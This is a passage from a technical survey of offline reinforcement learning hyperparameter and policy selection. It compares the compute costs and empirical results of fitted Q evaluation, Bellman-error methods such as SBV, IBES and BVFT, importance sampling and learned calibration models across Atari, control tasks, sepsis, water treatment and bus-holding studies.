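| FQE with several settings, then BVFT-PE | $mL$ FQE runs | $mL^2$ comparisons for each grid |
| Learned dynamics model | One model | Simulated episodes for every policy |

In theory, SBV and FQE require the same amount of computation. Both make several passes over the training data for every candidate, while the squared TD error needs only one pass over the smaller validation set. If the training set is four times as large as the validation set and training takes 20 passes, SBV processes 80 times as many transitions as the squared TD error. Each transition also takes more computation because SBV updates the network's weights.

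SBV took under ten minutes on Zitovsky and colleagues' non-Atari tasks. On Atari, it took almost a week per log on six A100 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 42 GPU-days, and FQE took about two weeks on the same hardware. Training the deep network for all 50 rounds took about six days on one A100, so selection could require several times as much computation as training.

SBV was faster than FQE partly because its regressions stopped training when the held-out error stopped falling, and the researchers stopped scoring candidates from a training run once the five best had not changed for five rounds. The second rule worked because SBV, unlike FQE, tended to give very high scores to Q-functions from late in training. SBV's network was much larger than FQE's, but SBV processed more transitions at a time and didn't need a second, slowly updated copy of the network to compute targets.

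Liu and colleagues (2026) report that IBES and FQE runs on Atari each took under six hours on one V100, an older GPU. The week for SBV covers a whole log with up to 100 candidates, while the six hours are for one run, so these times don't show that IBES needs over 100 times less compute than SBV. If a run scores a single candidate, 90 candidates could take up to 540 hours, or about 22 GPU-days. The networks and stopping rules also differ, and neither paper timed SBV and IBES on the same log.

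Pairwise scoring avoids training, but the computation grows with the square of the number of candidates. With 50,000 transitions, BVFT makes about 11 million simple updates per grid for 15 candidates and 4.5 billion for 300. Zhang and Jiang suggest running BVFT in small groups first, then again on the best candidate from each group. Splitting 300 candidates into 20 groups of 15 would reduce the number of comparisons from 90,000 to 4,900. If $Q^*$ is among the candidates, it should be selected in both rounds, given enough data. The result is less clear when no candidate is exact, because a group may then lack a function good enough to reveal the others' errors. Zhang and Jiang did not test the grouping.

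In the combined method, the comparisons take little compute relative to the FQE runs. Running FQE with six settings for every Atari candidate would take about 12 weeks per log on Zitovsky and colleagues' hardware.

Simulation can also take a lot of computation. In their 2025 Hopper experiments, Liu and colleagues simulated about 12 million episodes for one target policy. They saved the predictions and reused them for every selector, and the selection itself took negligible time. Selectors that take one step in one simulator and continue in another need separate episodes for every pair of simulators, so the researchers tested those selectors with only five candidates. All this simulation is needed because the candidates are simulators. An engineer whose candidates are neural networks can read off their predictions directly.

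### How much tuning can gain

This effort is worthwhile only if the candidates differ enough. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of evidence on this question in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, usually trying about 200 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm on each dataset.

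Changing the hyperparameters made more difference than changing the random seed in 92 per cent of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83 per cent with outliers removed. But among the best quarter of settings, the two made a similar difference. A selector therefore gains much more from avoiding poor settings than from finding the very best one.

Tuning also changed which algorithm did better. On 49 datasets, BCQ did better than IQL with published settings but worse after tuning. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, though the ranking took longer to settle.

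Omi and colleagues scored every policy by running it for 100 episodes in its environment. Their results therefore show how much a perfect selector could gain, and someone with only logged data would gain less. Trying more settings is also riskier offline, because each new candidate is another chance for a large overestimate.

They also tested a way to avoid selection. For each algorithm, they took the best 10 per cent of settings on other datasets and used the median value of each hyperparameter as the new default. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results from 25 unseen environments. A score of 0 is the return of a random policy, and 1 is the average return in the dataset.

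| Settings | Score |
|---|---|
| Defaults of a standard software library | 0.47 |
| Medians from other datasets | 0.70 |
| Best quarter of settings after tuning in the environment | 0.93 |

The new defaults gave half the gain from full tuning without testing in the target environment. They are a useful baseline for offline selection, since a selector that does worse is not worth the computation. The remaining gap is hard to close with fixed defaults because the most important hyperparameter often changes from one dataset to another. For continuous control, the most important hyperparameter overall was the discount factor for BCQ and the number of hidden units for Decision Transformer.

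The same data can also help decide which algorithms to try. Omi and colleagues trained a model to recommend three of ten algorithms from a description of the dataset. Its recommendations included the best algorithm for 63 per cent of datasets, compared with 47 per cent for always recommending the three algorithms that were best on average. This would leave a selector with fewer candidates to score, which matters most for methods that train a new model for each candidate.

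### Choosing hyperparameters in a learned model

If the chosen policy will keep learning after deployment, the engineer also has to choose settings for that learning. One way to do this is to learn a model of the environment from the log, called a calibration model, then run the learning algorithm in it with different settings and compare the results. The model's predictions can be inaccurate as long as it ranks the settings correctly.

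In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested calibration models at a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. Earlier work had tested them only in simple simulations. The researchers had to choose the learning rate for an agent that predicted future sensor readings of membrane pressure, water temperature and cloudiness. They had no simulator of the plant, so they replayed later sensor data to find out which learning rates actually worked best.

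The researchers compared two neural networks with two nearest-neighbour models, which look up similar moments in the log and continue with what happened next. Each nearest-neighbour model was a set of five versions that left out different blocks of the log, and the researchers judged a learning rate by its worst rank among the five. With one week of data, the nearest-neighbour models generally ranked the learning rates correctly, but the neural networks did not, and their simulated readings tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps.

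The researchers had tuned the neural networks by how well they predicted the next reading in held-out data. That loss is easy to measure, but a low loss didn't ensure good simulations over thousands of steps. The nearest-neighbour models also have settings. One measured similarity with a learned representation that the researchers had tuned for the pressure sensor, and it did worse than plain distance on the other two sensors.

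Building a nearest-neighbour model from every tenth reading in a year of data took about ten hours on an ordinary four-core processor. It covered a wider range of behaviour than the one-week model, but its simulations were not consistently closer to the real readings.

In a second test, the agent first trained on six months of data, and a calibration model built from the other six months was used to choose the learning rate for further training. Very small learning rates worked well a week after the training period but did worse one and three months later, when conditions at the plant had changed more. The calibration model led to similar learning rates for all three periods. Starting its simulations from states similar to those of the later period hardly helped, even though this used data that an engineer would not have had in advance.

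The agent at the plant only made predictions. For control, a calibration model would also have to predict the effects of actions, including ones the operators rarely took.

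## What direct comparisons have found

The guarantees suggest that FQE is safer when no candidate is close to optimal, and that Bellman-error selection is easier to tune when at least one is. The earliest experiments to run both methods on the same candidates clearly favoured OPE, while later ones gave mixed results.

### The first comparisons, 2020 and 2021

Paine and colleagues tested 256 policies on each of ten simulated control tasks, the hardest of which was steering a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom from camera images. A quarter of the policies came from behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions. Half came from critic regularised regression (CRR), which mainly imitates the logged actions that its Q-function rates highly. The rest came from D4PG, which maximises its Q-function with no constraint to keep the policy close to the data. They ran each policy for 100 episodes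 to measure its true value, then checked which offline statistics ranked the policies correctly.

FQE's average prediction for the starting states ranked the policies best. Its rank correlation with the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks for behaviour cloning and CRR. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation was quite low for D4PG and for all three algorithms combined. The same prediction from the Q-function learned in training came second. A third statistic, the average Q-value in successful episodes minus the average over the whole log, generally did worse than both, even though the researchers chose the definition of "successful" that suited it best.

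Ranking by TD error did poorly, but this was a weak test of Bellman-error selection. Paine and colleagues averaged the TD errors without squaring them, so positive and negative errors cancelled. In the three-state example, this average is zero for both the wrong values and the true ones. Their TD error also used the policy's own next action instead of the best one, so it averages zero for the exact value function of any policy, however bad. Paine and colleagues themselves suggest that TD error measures the quality of the Q-function more than the quality of the policy.

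Tang and Wiens trained their 96 sepsis policies with fitted Q-iteration on 10,000 simulated patients and used another 10,000 for validation. Treatments in both sets were random, which gave good coverage. The table shows the average rank correlation over ten repetitions.

| Selector | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model of the environment | 0.66 |
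| Weighted doubly robust, with FQE | 0.64 |
| TD error | below 0.3 |
| Predictions of the trained Q-function | below 0.3 |

The gap between OPE and the TD error is large, but two features of the experiment may have widened it. Treatments in the simulator have random effects, so a squared TD error would contain the variance of the target as well as the Bellman error. A third of the candidate functions also had only one or two rounds of training. Because rewards came only at the end of an episode, these functions probably predicted values near zero for most patients, which tends to keep TD errors small. Removing the variance by regression would solve the first problem but not the second.

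Tang and Wiens also proposed a way to use FQE with less computation. Weighted importance sampling needs one model of the doctors' behaviour for all the candidates, while FQE needs a separate run for each. They therefore ranked all 96 policies by importance sampling and ran FQE only on the top-ranked ones. For every shortlist size they tried, regret was similar to or lower than with FQE on the full set. Shortlists of 24 and 48 policies gave the lowest regret, and a shortlist of 24 needs only a quarter of the FQE runs. Averaging the two methods' scores or ranks also worked about as well as FQE, but it doesn't reduce computation because both methods have to score every policy.

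Fu and colleagues' DeepOPE benchmark dates from the same period. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it provides logs and policies from two collections of tasks, with policies saved at exponentially increasing intervals during training. It scores selectors by absolute error, regret and rank correlation. Zhang and Jiang did not test BVFT on DeepOPE because the benchmark focuses on selection without value functions. A good result for FQE on this benchmark therefore shows that FQE is better than other OPE methods, but not that it is better than selection by Bellman error.

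### SBV against importance sampling and FQE

Zitovsky and colleagues compared both families in 2023, using SBV, a regression-based estimate of the Bellman error. In the bicycle and mobile health simulations, they scored each selector by the average true value of its top three policies. SBV was the only method that did well on both tasks. Importance sampling failed on the bicycle task but did much better in mobile health, where episodes lasted 25 steps and rewards were frequent. FQE's results depended on its settings, as the previous section showed.

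The Atari experiments used logs recorded while a DQN agent was learning to play. Each log provided 10 million transitions for training and 2.5 million for validation. There were 100 candidates per log, using the same shallow and deep networks as before, except in Pong, which had 50 per log, all shallow. The table repeats the earlier scores and adds those for the two OPE methods. As before, 0 per cent is the worst possible choice of five policies and 100 per cent is the best. The ranges cover three logs per game, except for FQE, which was run on only one.

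| Game | SBV | Squared TD error | Importance sampling | FQE, one log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% (93–98) | 87% (77–98) | 66% (45–90) | 98% |
| Breakout | 81% (73–90) | 64% (43–77) | 37% (34–39) | 41% |
| Asterix | 69% (62–74) | 60% (51–67) | 43% (37–55) | 53% |
| Seaquest | 65% (60–71) | 47% (44–52) | 24% (13–34) | 34% |

In Breakout, Asterix and Seaquest, FQE's score was below SBV's lowest score on any of the three logs, so an unlucky choice of log cannot explain the difference. FQE's bias towards shallow candidates, described in the previous section, may explain much of it. In Pong, where every candidate was shallow, FQE had the highest score in the table. If FQE had used a deep network itself, it might have done better in the other games too.

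### FQE and IBES on small control tasks

Liu and colleagues compared FQE with IBES in 2026, using their 90 CQL candidates for Cartpole, Acrobot and the random versions of both. They gave FQE a fixed network with 256 hidden units and rejected any policy whose estimate exceeded the largest possible return by more than 100.

The experiments used two kinds of log for selection. The first came from running a mixture of all the candidate policies, so it covered each of them well. The second also contained episodes from an optimal policy that sometimes took random actions. The experiments measured top-1 regret, averaged over ten runs.

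IBES often had lower regret than FQE with few episodes, while FQE generally did very well with about 1,000. With the larger log, IBES did better when the near-optimal episodes were included, especially on Cartpole. Even with these episodes, FQE did badly on the random version of Cartpole and IBES did badly on Acrobot.

Liu and colleagues take the improvement in IBES as support for their theory, in which Bellman-error selection needs data on an optimal policy. But the extra episodes also made the log more diverse, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. According to the two-term bound, a log only has to cover the candidates to allow a good choice among them, and both logs did. Greater diversity could have helped by exposing errors in states the candidates rarely visited. It would also have changed the distribution over which IBES averages Bellman errors, which may have changed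 how it ranked the candidates. Adding equally varied episodes from a poor policy instead would test whether the log has to contain near-optimal behaviour.

### Shortlisting by FQE, then choosing by Bellman error

The two methods failed for different reasons. When FQE did badly, it had often greatly overestimated one candidate's value. When IBES did badly, the function with the smallest Bellman error was often not optimal. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the methods by taking the ten policies with the highest FQE estimates and choosing the one with the smallest Bellman error.

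| Candidate | True value | FQE estimate | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Slightly worse | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Overestimated by FQE | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Barely trained | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

FQE alone picks the third candidate, and the Bellman error alone picks the fourth, which is barely trained but has the smallest error. The FQE shortlist excludes the fourth candidate, and the well-trained candidate has the smallest Bellman error of the remaining three. FQE doesn't have to rank the best policy first, as long as that policy is on the shortlist.

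In the experiments, this combination performed consistently well, and better than either method alone. It takes little more computation than FQE, since with 90 candidates it needs 90 FQE runs but only ten sets of regressions. The second method here corrects the mistakes of the first, whereas Tang and Wiens used their shortlist mainly to save computation.

The evidence comes from small tasks and one shortlist size, with logs that covered every candidate. Both steps could fail if coverage is poor, because neither FQE nor the Bellman error can detect that a candidate overvalues an action missing from the log.

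### Why the Atari results disagree

Liu and colleagues also compared FQE and IBES on Breakout and Seaquest. They sampled a million transitions from different stages of a DQN agent's training, used half to train CQL policies and half to select among them, and repeated the selection with five datasets. One set of candidates came from the first 500,000 training steps and another from the second 500,000. Neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat a random choice. FQE was less sensitive than IBES to the set of candidates, but its results varied a great deal between datasets.

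They also plotted FQE's estimates against the policies' true returns. Each point represents one policy and one of five evaluation datasets. Accurate rankings would make the points rise together from left to right and bring Kendall's coefficient close to 1, but neither happens in either game. (The caption gives the number of policies as 90, while the settings listed in the appendix give 60.)

These coefficients may make FQE look worse than it was. Each game has one coefficient, which seems to cover the points from all five datasets together. If FQE ranked the policies perfectly on each dataset but its estimates were shifted by very different amounts from one dataset to another, the combined coefficient would be only 0.2. Such shifts don't matter to someone who ranks all the policies on a single log. But FQE also did poorly in the comparison with random choice, which avoids this problem.

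Both studies found FQE unreliable on Breakout and Seaquest. Bellman-error selection did well in the 2023 study and poorly in the 2026 one, though the set-ups differ in many ways.

| | Zitovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-error method | SBV | IBES |
| Candidates | DQN with a shallow and a deep network, saved after each of 50 rounds | CQL with three penalty strengths, saved every 50,000 steps |
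| Longest training | 32 million steps | 1 million steps |
| Training data | 10 million transitions | 500,000 transitions |
| Selection data | Training data plus 2.5 million transitions | 500,000 separate transitions |
| Measure | Average return of the top five, scaled between worst and best | Top-1 regret compared with random choice |

Neither group tested its selector on the other's candidates, so any explanation has to be inferred from these differences. The most likely explanation is the quality of the candidates. Some of the deep DQN networks had low Bellman errors, and SBV performed much worse when Zitovsky and colleagues left them out. The CQL candidates may have included no Q-function with a low Bellman error, because CQL's penalty on actions missing from the log can pull a Q-function away from its Bellman backup. The penalty strengths were 0.5, 4 and 5 on Atari but at most 1 on the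 small control tasks, where IBES did well. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute their result for the early Breakout candidates to the lack of any close to optimal.

The DQN candidates may also have been easier to tell apart. In three of the four games, the best policies came from the deep network, so a selector could score well largely by ranking that design higher. The CQL candidates differed only in penalty strength and length of training. But differences in design can't explain SBV's high score in Pong, where all the candidates had the same design.

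The amount of data probably mattered too. SBV's regressions had 20 times as many training transitions as Liu and colleagues had for selection, and Atari backups are hard to predict. IBES predicts Bellman errors rather than backups, but the errors are easy to learn only for candidates already close to $Q^*$.

Coverage is harder to assess. Both studies used recordings of DQN agents learning to play, so their logs probably covered a similar range of behaviour, though the smaller samples contained fewer examples of each situation. Liu and colleagues warn that their Atari data may cover the candidates poorly because none of it was collected with those policies, whereas their small tasks did include such data. But CQL policies usually stay closer to the logged actions than DQN policies do, so coverage alone would have made selection harder in the study with DQN candidates.

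Finally, the measures differ. An average over five policies is more stable than the result of a single choice, and the 2023 scale doesn't show how well a random choice would do. Suppose that five of 100 policies earn 100 points, five earn 0 and the other 90 earn 70. Choosing five at random would then score 68 per cent on average. Depending on how the candidates' returns are distributed, SBV's 65 per cent on Seaquest could be much better than chance or no better. SBV's advantage over FQE holds either way, since both are scored on the same scale.

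A third Atari comparison suggests that half a million transitions can be enough for some methods related to Bellman error. Zhang and Jiang tested BVFT and FQE on five games, with candidates from another offline algorithm, BCQ, and measured how good each method's top two policies were. The methods performed equally well with a million transitions. BVFT did almost as well with 50,000 as with a million, while FQE became much worse with less data. Zhang and Jiang had even helped FQE by giving it the network design that produced the best policy in one of the games, Asterix. BVFT may have needed less data than a regression would because it doesn't train a network. The BCQ candidates also differed in network design and learning rate as well as length of training, which may have made good ones easier to recognise.

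Zitovsky and colleagues have published over 1,000 trained Atari Q-functions along with their code. Running IBES on those Q-functions and SBV on the CQL candidates would show whether the disagreement came from the candidates or the selectors.

### Continuous actions favour OPE

Zhang and Jiang's results for simulated robots were very different from their Atari results. With the Q-functions from training, no method that avoided OPE, including BVFT's variants for continuous actions, consistently beat a random ranking. These variants worked well once FQE had refitted the Q-functions, but no better than ranking the policies by FQE's own values, so Zhang and Jiang conclude that most of the improvement came from FQE.

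This fits the results of Paine and colleagues, whose tasks also had continuous actions. In such tasks, the separately trained policy can become good long before its Q-function does, which makes the Q-function's Bellman error a poor measure of the policy's quality. The favourable results for Bellman-error selection come from tasks with discrete actions and policies that are greedy for their Q-functions. Tang and Wiens also used greedy policies, but they used only the TD error.

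### Heuristics in current use

Many engineers use neither Bellman-error selection nor off-policy evaluation. Liu and colleagues note that researchers introducing a new offline algorithm often choose its settings with a rule that is designed for that algorithm and has no performance guarantee. Zhang and Jiang report that practitioners often pick the Q-function with the highest predictions, and they cite a recommender system as an example. That rule gave uneven results in Zhang and Jiang's own tests.

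A recent example comes from bus control. Buses on a busy route tend to bunch because a late bus has more passengers to pick up and falls further behind. Operators can hold a bus at a stop to restore the spacing. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained holding policies from the GPS records of buses that nobody had deliberately held, treating unusually long travel times as if they were holds. They tested the policies in a simulator of a 43-stop route in Chengdu, China.

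To choose among policies trained with different hyperparameters, Shen and colleagues followed the procedure of Paine and colleagues but left out FQE. They ranked each policy by the average prediction of its own critic in the last round of training. This ranking requires no extra model, and its rank correlation with the simulated returns was 0.67. The critics underestimated returns, whereas those of Paine and colleagues overestimated them. Shen and colleagues think the underestimates arose because uncontrolled buses mostly produce low rewards. The bias did little harm to the ranking because it affected all the policies.

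The policies formed two clusters, and those in one cluster had learned almost nothing useful. The critic's predictions separated the clusters well, which may account for much of the correlation. The ranking within the better cluster matters more for the final choice. The table shows the five policies with the highest predictions and the best policy overall. Headway variation is the standard deviation of the time between buses.

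| Policy | Headway variation | Average hold |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the set | 96 s | 28 s |
| Five selected policies | 125 s | 15 s |
| | 111 s | 18 s |
| | 117 s | 17 s |
| | 98 s | 28 s |
| | 113 s | 44 s |

One of the five was almost as good as the best policy. Three others held buses for less time but kept them less evenly spaced, and the last was worse on both measures. According to Shen and colleagues, four of the five kept buses more evenly spaced for the same holding time than a policy trained online. They suggest running the selected policies on different days and keeping the one that works best. A bus company can probably run such a trial, but a hospital may not be able to. The study didn't compare the critic's predictions with FQE or a Bellman-error method, so it doesn't show whether either would have chosen better. For their main results, the researchers selected the hyperparameters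 by testing policies in the simulator.
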